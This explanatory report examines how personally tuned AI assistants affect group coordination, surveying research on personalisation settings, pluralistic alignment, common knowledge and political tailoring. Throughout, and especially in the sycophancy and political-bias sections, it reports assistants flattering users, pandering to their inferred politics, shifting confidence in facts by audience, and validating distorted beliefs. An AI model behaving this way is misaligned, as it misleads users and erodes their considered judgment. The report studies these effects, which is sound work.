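# Individually steerable AI assistants and collective coordination

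## What are individually steerable assistants, and what does acting together require?

An individually steerable assistant is an AI system whose answers and actions each user can tune to their own values, views and goals. Users can do this through written instructions, the assistant's record of earlier conversations, or further training of the underlying model. The usual argument for such assistants is that they give each person help that suits them. Their effect on groups is less settled. Some writers expect that people with separately tuned assistants will find it harder to agree on what needs doing and then do it. Others expect assistants to make joint projects easier to arrange than ever before.

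Suppose a river town of a thousand households must decide whether to build a flood barrier, and each resident hears about the plan only through a personally tuned assistant. A shopkeeper who once asked for warnings about anything that raises local taxes gets a note on the levy that would pay for the barrier. A parent who lives by the water gets flood maps. A birdwatcher gets two paragraphs on the marsh that the barrier would drain. A tenant who asked for no local politics hears nothing. Each briefing follows its reader's wishes and may be accurate. But the shopkeeper doesn't know what the parent has read, and the council needs a majority vote and money from most households before the autumn rains.

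### What people can tune in late 2026

The simplest way to steer an assistant is with standing instructions, which the user writes once and which apply to every conversation. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* lists a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, also takes account-wide instructions, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes additional instructions for single projects, where a user can define perspectives for Claude to adopt. The advice in OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) covers job roles, tone, bullet points and tables. But the instructions are free text, and 1,500 characters is about 250 words, which is enough for the shopkeeper to set out a whole view of public spending and ask the assistant to judge every proposal by it.

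Memory requires less effort from the user but also gets less oversight. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the software selects what is relevant to each answer. Users can read and correct a summary of what it holds, though the summary may omit details. Memory can also change the wording of a web search, so a known diet or location can narrow a search for restaurants. This matters more for the flood town than any tone setting, because it affects what information the assistant finds.

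Memory is on by default for Claude's individual plans, but it leaves out politics, religious beliefs, health and similar subjects unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* illustrates the opt-in with a gluten allergy that recipe suggestions should respect; the same setting covers politics. Google's *Personal Intelligence*, an optional beta feature, lets the Gemini assistant use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube as well as past chats and the user's instructions. Google excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria from the rollout.

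Choosing a personality for an AI assistant changes less than the term suggests. ChatGPT has a default personality and six alternatives, from Professional to Cynical, and OpenAI states that the choice "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* adds separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emoji. In the company's sample answers, all seven personalities give the same fact, that ants farm fungi. The answers differ slightly on whether an hour's silence after a text message is worth worrying about, which is a question of judgement. The Professional version replies that the user is probably overthinking it, while the Efficient version replies that the evidence supports no conclusion.

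Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples, could change an assistant most deeply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists research methods of this kind, including personalised reward models, which learn to score answers as a particular user would. These methods are laboratory work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not list fine-tuning among their settings for ordinary users. OpenAI is also withdrawing the fine-tuning service it sold to developers. Its *Deprecations* page records that the service closed to new organisations on May 7, 2026, and that existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, can still be fine-tuned. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines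 offers its model Inkling for fine-tuning on its own platform, Tinker, as demand grows from firms that want to customise models.

So the main products give users good control over an assistant's manner and context, but control over its values goes mostly to users who write their values down or opt in to having them remembered. Findings about today's users are therefore only weak evidence about a town where everyone has an assistant fully tuned to their values.

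### Steerable pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls the design aim behind value tuning "steerable pluralism". A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully adopt whichever perspective someone asks it to. Formally, let *A* be a set of attributes, such as values, schools of thought or cultures. A model *M* is steerably pluralistic with respect to *A* if, for a query *x* and an attribute *a* in *A*, the answer *M*(*x*, *a*) is consistent with *a* or follows from it.

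The motive is fairness. Sorensen and colleagues point to evidence that many language models lean towards the views of wealthy, liberal, white American men, and a model that cannot be steered away from those views is of little use to people who do not share them. They also note two difficulties. Someone has to decide which attributes belong in *A*, since few people want a model that can be steered towards hate speech, and a broad attribute such as nationality encourages stereotyping.

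The definition tests each answer against its own attribute and places no condition on how *M*(*x*, *a*) relates to *M*(*x*, *b*). This matters for groups because a model could satisfy the definition even if the shopkeeper's briefing and the parent's had no facts in common.

Sorensen and colleagues also describe two other aims. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the whole range of reasonable views, so every resident would read the cases for the barrier, for raising the houses and for leaving the river alone. Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers match the spread of views in a population, so if 60% of the town favours the barrier, about 60% of the model's answers would too. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts the field by these aims, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* places personalisation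 under steerable pluralism.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) names three ways to treat a disagreement: personalising, preserving several positions, and turning to participatory decision-making. Personalising settles a question like which novel to read next, because each reader can have a different one. But the town can have only one barrier or none, so personalising can't settle that disagreement.

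### Whose goals an assistant serves

Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment from social alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on other people. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society at large, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Their example of a directly aligned but socially misaligned system is a recommendation system that a social network's developer builds to maximise engagement. It succeeds, but political polarisation rises steeply and the developer changes nothing.

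The flood town differs from that example in two ways. First, the operator in Korinek and Balwit's story is a company, and users are among the people harmed. With a steerable assistant, the user gives many of the orders, so the user is the principal, the economists' word for the person whose goals an agent is meant to serve. Second, the harm is harder to trace to a single source. A recommender that polarises a country is one system with one large effect, whereas no single briefing in the town does measurable damage. Replacing the tenant's assistant with a perfect one would leave the town about as badly placed as before.

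Current assistants are designed mainly for a single principal. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of what happens when other people are involved, and describes a "single-user assumption" throughout the technology. Standard chat formats have one slot for a human speaker, and the common training methods reduce feedback to a single score, with no separate place for people who want different things.

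### What acting together requires

Before a group can act, its members need to know certain things, and it matters who knows that the others know. *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (Ye, Jung and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms as follows.

*Shared knowledge* is what everyone knows, whether or not they know that others know it. In the town, every resident has privately read the same flood forecast.

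A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A forecast becomes common knowledge, for example, when a mayor reads it aloud in a full hall where all the residents can see one another listening.

*Common ground* is what people can take for granted in one another when they talk or act. Nobody can think through an endless chain of "she knows that I know", so people rely on a visible basis for common ground. Ye and colleagues, following the psychologist Herbert Clark and the philosopher David Lewis, set three conditions for a state of affairs to serve as this basis: everyone has the information that it holds, it indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and it indicates to everyone the fact in question. A high-water mark painted on a town's only bridge meets all three. The residents all cross the bridge and know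 that the others do too, and the mark shows how high the river once came.

Common ground can come from a public announcement or build up through many conversations. In a conversation, one person presents an idea and the other gives some sign of accepting it. An assistant can take part in that exchange, but when the shopkeeper asks it about the forecast and it replies, the understanding they reach is between the two of them and doesn't include the parent next door.

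Acting together depends on both knowledge and incentives. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of problems that groups face.

In a *coordination problem*, people want to match or divide up their actions but must guess what others will do. For example, fifty volunteers are willing to split evenly between filling sandbags at the north bank and the south bank, but none knows which bank needs more people. Talking can solve this because nobody gains by misleading the others.

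In a *collective action problem*, everyone gains if everyone contributes, but each gains more by leaving it to the others. Suppose the barrier costs 2 million euros, or 2,000 per household, and would save each household 5,000 euros in damage. If every household pays, each is 3,000 euros better off. But if protection is proportional to the money raised, a household that keeps its 2,000 euros loses only about five euros' worth of protection. Every household has the same incentive to keep its money, and if they all do, there is no barrier. Talk alone does not change that incentive, so the town needs a tax, a binding contract or some other way to make people pay their share.

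### The thesis and its rival

The worry about individually steerable assistants is really three claims, and each could be true without the others.

1. **A weaker shared agenda.** Agenda-setting is the process by which some issues, and not others, come to be seen by a public as the ones to deal with. If assistants choose what each person hears about, fewer issues will become everyone's issue. This differs from the filter bubble, an algorithm's selection of information that mostly confirms what a person already thinks. The tenant's views on the barrier go unconfirmed, because the tenant has never heard of it.
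2. **Less common knowledge.** Even if all thousand briefings carried the same forecast, no resident could tell that they did.
3. **Less joint action.** Groups will manage fewer of the things that they could do only together, such as building the barrier.

So far the support is mostly theoretical. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) conjectures that communities of belief could break up into isolated pairs of one human and one AI, each with its own standards of evidence. It calls this "atomisation" and presents it as the most extreme of three possible futures. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of why capitalism outlasts its crises, formally models how common knowledge leads to joint action. In that model, people whose media are fully personalised almost never rise up together, however aggrieved they are, because none of them can tell how many others feel the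 same. This result depends on the strong assumption that personalised media contain no public signal of how widespread discontent is. The assumption does not hold in a town with a siren or a noticeboard, and in the model a precise public signal restores people's ability to coordinate.

The results are more mixed in simulations by Ye and colleagues, where more choice does not always mean more fragmentation. Simulated people meet in pairs and try to settle on one of several competing items, such as slang terms. As the number of items grows, the population tends to split into clusters with separate common grounds, especially when speakers can see how listeners respond. When responses often go unseen and speakers take silence for rejection, one common ground spreads to everybody. When they take silence for acceptance and have many items to choose from, common ground collapses almost entirely.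 The model has no assistants in it, so it doesn't show which of these conditions they would create.

The rival thesis is that personal agents, meaning assistants that act for one user by booking, buying or negotiating, will make coordination easier. Much joint action fails because of transaction costs, the effort and expense of finding partners, reaching a deal and enforcing it. An agent could reduce all of these. Each household's agent might ask the other 999 agents what their households would pay, then sign a pledge that binds only if enough others sign, which would address the collective action problem directly. Bargaining proposals in the literature take this idea further. *Crisis without Collapse* partly agrees with the thesis. It accepts earlier findings that connectivity makes coordination easier, but argues that personalisation removes common knowledge at the same time. It calls the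 net effect "an empirical question, not a theorem".

The review by Chen and colleagues provides some evidence against the rival thesis, since it finds that assistants designed for one person can expose stored data to other users or mistake a bystander's words for the owner's. But the review included only studies that identified a risk, so its 58 studies show how things go wrong when several people are involved, not how often they go well.

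The dispute bears on the larger fear that humanity could gradually lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thought. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient" to prevent it. Several forms of resistance they mention, such as strikes, boycotts and votes, work only when many people act at once, so a loss of coordination would matter even if every AI obeyed its user. Their account of how coordination might weaken concerns states using AI to influence culture, not personal tuning. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges the mechanisms behind the overall scenario.

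## Does an assistant tuned to your values give you more control?

### The case against the average user

Most developers train an assistant on pooled human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to give answers that the model scores highly. When the judges disagree, this method in effect averages their preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, objects that the result suits an average user who may not exist. If 60% of the judges like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the assistant learns to be direct, which suits the other 40% of users badly. A user in the minority on length, tone and formality is served even worse. Gârbacea calls this "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in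 a single size.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) had already argued much of this in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. They complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which typically fewer than a hundred people supply the feedback for a model that hundreds of millions use. An ordinary language model predicts each word from the words before it, *p*(next word | words so far). Personalised alignment, as they define it, makes the prediction depend on the user as well, *p*(next word | words so far, user). They compare the result to a bespoke suit. They list autonomy among the benefits, since people who can decide how a model behaves may come to regard it as their own.

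Gârbacea also appeals to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet all of a few reasonable conditions. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it concerns rankings and reward models average scores. Gârbacea uses it to argue more loosely that any way of combining people's preferences favours some of them over others.

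Gârbacea imagines three users: one wants a formal style, one a casual style and one a technical style. Suppose each user scores their favourite style 10, the other two 0 and a blend 4.

| Style | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Casual | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Technical | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| Blend | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A developer who can ship only one style and chooses by average score will pick the blend, although it is nobody's favourite. Tuning the assistant to each user gives every user a score of 10, which raises the total from 12 to 30 without making anyone worse off. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, and Gârbacea claims that personalisation offers one.

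Suppose the same three people share a park. One wants dogs off the lead, one wants dogs on the lead, and one wants no dogs. All three could put up with a rule that allows dogs only before nine in the morning. The scores are the same as before, but the park can have only one rule. The compromise gives the best available total, 12, and no setting on anybody's assistant will raise it, because any rule that gives one person 10 gives the other two 0.

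Style is a *separable* choice, meaning that what one user gets doesn't affect the others' options. The park rule is a *shared* choice, in which everyone has to live with the same option. If *u*ᵢ(*x*) is user *i*'s score for option *x*, averaging picks the single *x* that maximizes the sum of all the *u*ᵢ(*x*), while tuning picks the best *x* for each user separately. The gain from tuning is the difference between the two totals, here 30 − 12 = 18, and it is available only when the choice is separable.

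So the park needs some way of combining preferences, even though Gârbacea's argument counts against combining them in the case of style. The result also depends on the method. If each person votes for a favourite, the three rules tie with one vote each and the compromise gets none. If they vote on the compromise against each rule in turn, it wins two to one every time. This is Arrow's difficulty again, and better-tuned assistants do not remove it.

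Gârbacea similarly distinguishes behaviour that mainly affects the user from behaviour that affects other people. Developers may freely tune style, tone and emphasis, which belong to the first kind. Factual accuracy and safety belong to the second and should stay the same for everybody. Value-laden topics fall in between and need safeguards. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) propose that national or supranational bodies set limits first, then the organisation that provides the model, with users free to tune within those bounds.

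Emphasis doesn't fit neatly on Gârbacea's first list, though. In the flood town, the tenant's request to hear no local politics is a setting about emphasis, and it affects only the tenant at first, but it affects others once the council needs the tenant's vote.

### Do people judge a matching assistant well?

The three-user example took each score of 10 at face value, but Kirk and colleagues do not claim that a personalised model gives people what they would endorse on reflection, particularly when it infers their wishes from behaviour alone.

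Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested how people respond to an assistant that resembles them. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK, who each spent three to five minutes discussing one of five topics, such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich, with a GPT-5 model. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model that was told to be either extroverted or introverted and to argue either for or against the motion.

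People trusted the model more when it shared their opinion. Participants who supported the motion more strongly tended to trust the model that argued for it more (a correlation of 0.29) and the model that argued against it less (−0.24). Ratings of competence, warmth and satisfaction followed the same pattern. Matching the model's personality to the participant's had no such effect, and introverts trusted the introverted model less than extroverts did.

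Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the model's agreement with them explains the higher competence ratings. Participants also misjudged the model's influence, finding the agreeing version more persuasive even though their opinions moved further after talking with the one that disagreed. A user who tunes an assistant to their own opinions may therefore trust it more than is warranted, though it is also less likely to change their mind. This is an extrapolation, because the participants did not tune their assistants and talked to them only briefly.

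### Does tuning make an assistant too agreeable?

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with the user. Deciding what counts as excessive is hard, because an assistant should agree with a user who is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages they wrote for invented users with known histories. Another model graded the replies, and in two checks it matched human judgements about 92% and 93% of the time.

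Placing a profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, the largest effect of any kind of context tested. Earlier conversation full of personal detail also raised it, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented user, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. So part of the effect doesn't depend on the assistant knowing what this particular user thinks. Personal talk alone seems to make a model more compliant.

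Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support for the usual explanation of sycophancy, that human judges reward it during training. In three large collections of human comparisons, judges preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference came from cases where the user was right. Support was stronger in some cases, depending on who was judging. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, volunteers on the open site Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators in a five-country project designed to capture diverse values leaned slightly against it.

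Memory seems to make sycophancy worse. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared models that reread earlier chats with models that used a memory system, which extracts facts from those chats and stores them. Across three memory systems and five models, the memory systems produced more sycophancy, and the extraction step accounted for a substantial part of the increase. This is a problem for the idea that tuning gives users control, because memory is the kind of tuning that users choose least deliberately.

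The effect does not appear in every model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but information about the user did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1. Memory profiles did not increase it in Llama 4 Scout either, perhaps because that model built them poorly. At least some assistants can evidently adapt to a person without giving in to them.

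### What does agreement do to people's decisions?

In the largest experiment on this question, an assistant that agreed too much still mostly left its users better off. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, including investing, forecasting the stock market and contributing to a public good. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI model, chatted with a version told to be more sycophantic, or had no chat, before making their choice.

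The ordinary model was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning, and it gave 63% more supporting than opposing arguments overall. Yet the chats moved people away from their first leanings, and the gap between the choices of those who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. On questions with a right answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Apparently the model both flattered and informed people, and the information had the larger effect. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82.3% expected the opposite result.

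The more sycophantic version better indicates what heavy tuning might do. It was 59 points more likely to raise an argument on the user's side, and its effect on the gap was statistically indistinguishable from no chat. So even strong sycophancy didn't push people further towards their initial leaning, but it removed most of the correction a chat would otherwise have provided.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, provide evidence that users can also tune an assistant in the other direction. They made four versions of one model that differed only in their system prompts, the written instructions that apply to a whole conversation. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, two others were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline was given no extra instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the objective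 version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

Any user can put something much like the objective prompt in their custom instructions, and so get a large gain in reliability from a few minutes' typing. However, people liked the objective version less. In one study, 200 participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in a second study, 198 got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. It made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or to the quality of their final emails, though people who debated with it were more likely to lose some confidence in their views. The researchers assigned the versions, and someone who asks for a blunt assistant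 may mind its bluntness less.

The results of these two experiments are compatible, although they seem to disagree about whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, and Naveed and Fain found that it did not improve ratings over the baseline. Participants in the second experiment gave lower ratings when the chatbot agreed with them *less* than usual. Ordinary assistants may already be about as agreeable as users like. That would fit Cheng and colleagues' finding, reported in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), that chatbots endorse users' views and conduct almost 50% more often than other people do and that users prefer this.

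An assistant's agreement may also have a downside outside the chat. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming AI with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges the user. The effect in its title would matter to a group because its members have to talk to one another to reach agreement.

### Control in real conversations

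Experiments can't show how often people lose control in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count a person as losing control if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. In one of their examples, which resembles the flood town, someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest might come to believe that the forest is scrubland, absorb the assistant's view of how much forests matter, or let it draft a public comment that misstates their position.

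It is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly counted conversations with the *potential* for such harm, using other Claude models to classify them. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When moderate cases were included, the rates were about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief. In another 0.018%, there were signs that a user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the assistant drafted and then regretting it.

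When users' beliefs were at risk, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright invention was rare. Users often asked for the validation and then built on it. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had visibly come to believe something false. The share was well below average when a user had made a value judgement or taken an action that went against their own values, and in those conversations the user had often already expressed regret.

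This is the best evidence against reading a user's score of 10 as a measure of control, but it is limited. The study covers one company's assistant, which most users had probably not tuned to their values, and it has no comparison with people who talked to a friend or to nobody. It cannot track what users did after they closed the chat, so it probably undercounts actual harm. Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving ratings had changed.

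### Being held to past preferences

Even an assistant that never flatters has to learn its user's values from the past, and those values can change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models this problem mathematically, treating values as positions in a space. *V* is what a user values now, *M* is the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* is the values that would serve the user best in present conditions. At each step, *M* moves a fraction λ of the way towards *V* as the assistant updates. *V* moves a fraction α of the way towards *M* because the assistant influences the user, and a fraction *w* of the way towards *E* because the user learns from experience. The full model also includes friends' influence and some random exploration.

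Suppose conditions change at a steady speed *v*. To keep up with the user, *M* must also move at speed *v*, and it does so only when it trails *V* by *v*/λ. At that distance it pulls the user back by α*v*/λ per step. The user's own learning has to overcome this pull as well as match the drift, so the user ends up behind the times by

lag = (*v*/*w*)(1 + α/λ).

With the default settings in the simulations (*v* = 0.002, *w* = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant's influence. If the assistant updates ten times more slowly, the lag rises from 0.08 to 0.44.

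The user may not notice, because people in the model use an assistant less as it drifts from their own values, but not as it drifts from the outside world. At the default settings, the assistant follows the user so closely that the user still relies on it more than 99% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap", and sycophancy makes it worse by hiding any remaining gap. They also consider institutions that follow what most people value. Everyone's lag then slows these institutions too, so people's private settings affect the public.

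The model implies all this, but nobody has measured it. It assumes that assistants pull people towards their recorded values. Eder and colleagues found that participants changed their minds less after talking to an AI model that agreed with them, which is at most consistent with that assumption. The model also assumes that people ought to end up at *E*. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a society can drift somewhere bad, such as towards weaker protection of human rights, and that an anchor in past values might then be useful.

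Making the assistant update faster helps up to a point. In the formula, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the lag from 0.08 to 0.048, close to the 0.04 that users would have without the assistant's influence. But Tomašev and colleagues warn that very fast updating could make an assistant swing back and forth. They also simulate an assistant that reduces its influence whenever the user falls out of step with conditions. This assistant recovers better from sudden change, but somebody has to decide what counts as out of step. If the developer decides, the user has given up some of the control that tuning was meant to provide.

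Adapting faster also doesn't help an assistant tell a change of mind from a lapse. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. For example, someone who has resolved to give up meat might ask whether to eat the meat dish a generous host has just served. If the assistant holds them to their resolution, it may be enforcing a value they have outgrown, but if it always adapts to what they want in the moment, it will treat every temptation as a new conviction.

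Lang proposes that the assistant reason through the question with the user. It would keep one picture of how the person currently lives and another of the person they hope to become, point out where the two conflict, and ask whether the user is reconsidering the goal or only finding it hard. Radical changes of course would need good reasons. The aim is to serve considered values, those a person still holds after thinking them over, which are a better target than either their old preferences or their latest ones. This requires an assistant that will challenge its user, a quality that Naveed and Fain's participants rated lower. Users who find the questions tiresome can also tell a steerable assistant to stop asking them.

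## Do assistants make people's information and views more different or more alike?

Separately tuned assistants can divide a group only if they tell its members different things, and the effect depends on what differs. If two residents of the flood town get different forecasts of the water level, they disagree about the facts. If they get the same forecast, but one reads mostly about the levy and the other mostly about evacuation routes, they may agree on every fact and still come to the town hall expecting to discuss different subjects. Their assistants could also present the same facts and focus on the same topics, but recommend different votes.

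### What custom instructions and memory change

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested settings available to ordinary ChatGPT users. They used two sets of four opinions, on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. One set matched the views of typical Republican voters in the United States and the other those of typical Democrats. They entered each set as custom instructions and, on separate accounts, stored it in ChatGPT's memory. Then they asked eight questions on other subjects and compared the answers with those ChatGPT gave when it had no information about the user.

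The facts ChatGPT gave changed little with the user's politics. Its choice of news stories varied a lot from day to day, but not by politics. All versions listed much the same scientific developments, described the effects of climate change in similar terms, and presented voter registration as necessary.

ChatGPT's emphasis and advice changed more. Asked for the world's three biggest problems, ChatGPT with Republican instructions listed geopolitical conflict, economic inequality, and technological disruption with misinformation. With Democratic instructions, it listed climate change, global inequality and authoritarianism. Asked how to improve the world, the Republican version suggested church programmes and secure borders, while the Democratic version suggested girls' education and renewable energy. None of the four opinions mentioned religion, borders or the climate, so ChatGPT had inferred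 the rest of a political outlook from a few clues. These results support the worry that people will lose a shared agenda better than the worry that they will lose shared facts.

The wording is harder to interpret. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. Answers under Republican and Democratic instructions averaged 0.24. But the two Republican versions, one set through instructions and the other through memory, averaged only 0.23, so politics can't explain most of why the wording differed. ChatGPT's answers also vary when the same person repeats a question, and the researchers asked most questions only once per version. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

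ChatGPT stored one set of opinions in memory more easily than the other. After 20 messages against diversity programmes and ten expressing doubts about vaccination, it had stored neither of these views, and the researchers had to tell it explicitly to remember them.

### How far answers follow a user's politics

Stating a political identity can have a much larger effect. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, American survey questions and checked whether each answer was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. For the 500 questions that divide the parties most, they changed only a short preamble about who was asking.

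| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| No identity given | 70–77% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |

The shift was larger for conservatives partly because the default answers were already close to the Democrats' and had little room to move further in that direction. The default answers may themselves be tailored to the kind of person the models assume is asking. When the researchers gave no identity and asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favourite 75% of the time. When asked who the person probably was, the models mostly suggested a researcher, pollster or academic, which is a reasonable guess given that the questions were multiple-choice.

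Because few people announce their party before asking a question, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) had scripted users reveal their opinions in small talk, ask a question and then press twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations, the answers depended on which company made the assistant as well as on the user's views. On abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards every user's position, while Google's Gemma refused to take a position for anyone. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but did not side with them. Grok 4.3 sided with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave every user the same firm answer. All six agreed with users about pineapple on pizza, so the ones that held back on politics could tailor their answers.

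Two neighbours who disagree about abortion would therefore get much the same answer from Gemma but quite different answers from GPT-5.5. An average score can hide this difference. On a scale from 0 to 10, a system that always gives a balanced answer averages 5, and so does one whose answers score 0 for half its users and 10 for the other half.

Assistants' default political lean also varies by country and by the kind of question. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) summarises work on Japan by Miyazaki and colleagues, who found that answers favour the ruling party when users state no position and shift substantially towards the user's position when they state one. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums.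 Timoneda reports that most models lean left on the questionnaire but vote like moderates on the referendums.

Models respond differently when users argue for a position than when they state an identity. In debates reported in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models had adopted the user's position by the final turn 68.4% of the time when it was progressive and 26.7% when it was conservative. For conservative positions, the rate was 37.0% when a left-wing user argued for them and 10.8% when a radical-right user did. Models may therefore agree less with right-wing users who argue for a position than Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest.

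A chatbot's voting advice can be tailored to each voter and still favor one party overall. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compares a chatbot's advice to German voters with a formula that picks the party closest to each voter's positions, giving more weight to issues the voter cares about. Following the chatbot's advice would have given just over half of the voters a party closer to their views, and just over 12% a party further away. But in one comparison, the chatbot recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula recommended it to 19%.

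Some evidence suggests that assistants also present facts and sources differently to different users. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play five political characters, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, in conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines. ChatGPT and Grok recommended different news sources to different characters and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. *AI Pandering* reports that they converged on the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. The characters had instructions to keep trying to persuade the chatbot, so these results apply best to users who argue hard. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu made plain requests for news in new chats, which may be why they found no such pattern.

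Web search may limit the effect. Mochizuki and Noguchi collected 3,861 answers about political parties in the United States and Japan from GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with search on. Profiles describing the user's ideology and political knowledge made little difference to the kinds of publisher the answers cited. But they sorted publishers by how hard it is for an outsider to place material with them, so answers to two users could still have cited different newspapers from the same category.

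### Evidence that assistants make people more alike

Other researchers worry instead that people who start with different opinions may end up producing similar text, because a few companies' models now help a large part of the world write.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Among those who let it write much of the text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than among people without a chatbot. This is a relative difference, so if 20 in 100 essays were neutral without a chatbot, about 34 in 100 would be neutral with heavy use. The heavy users found their essays less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as people without a chatbot were with theirs.

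The finding is weaker than it sounds because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Those who had it write their essays may have had weaker opinions to begin with. People who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the control group. The experiment also covered only one question, which was not very political.

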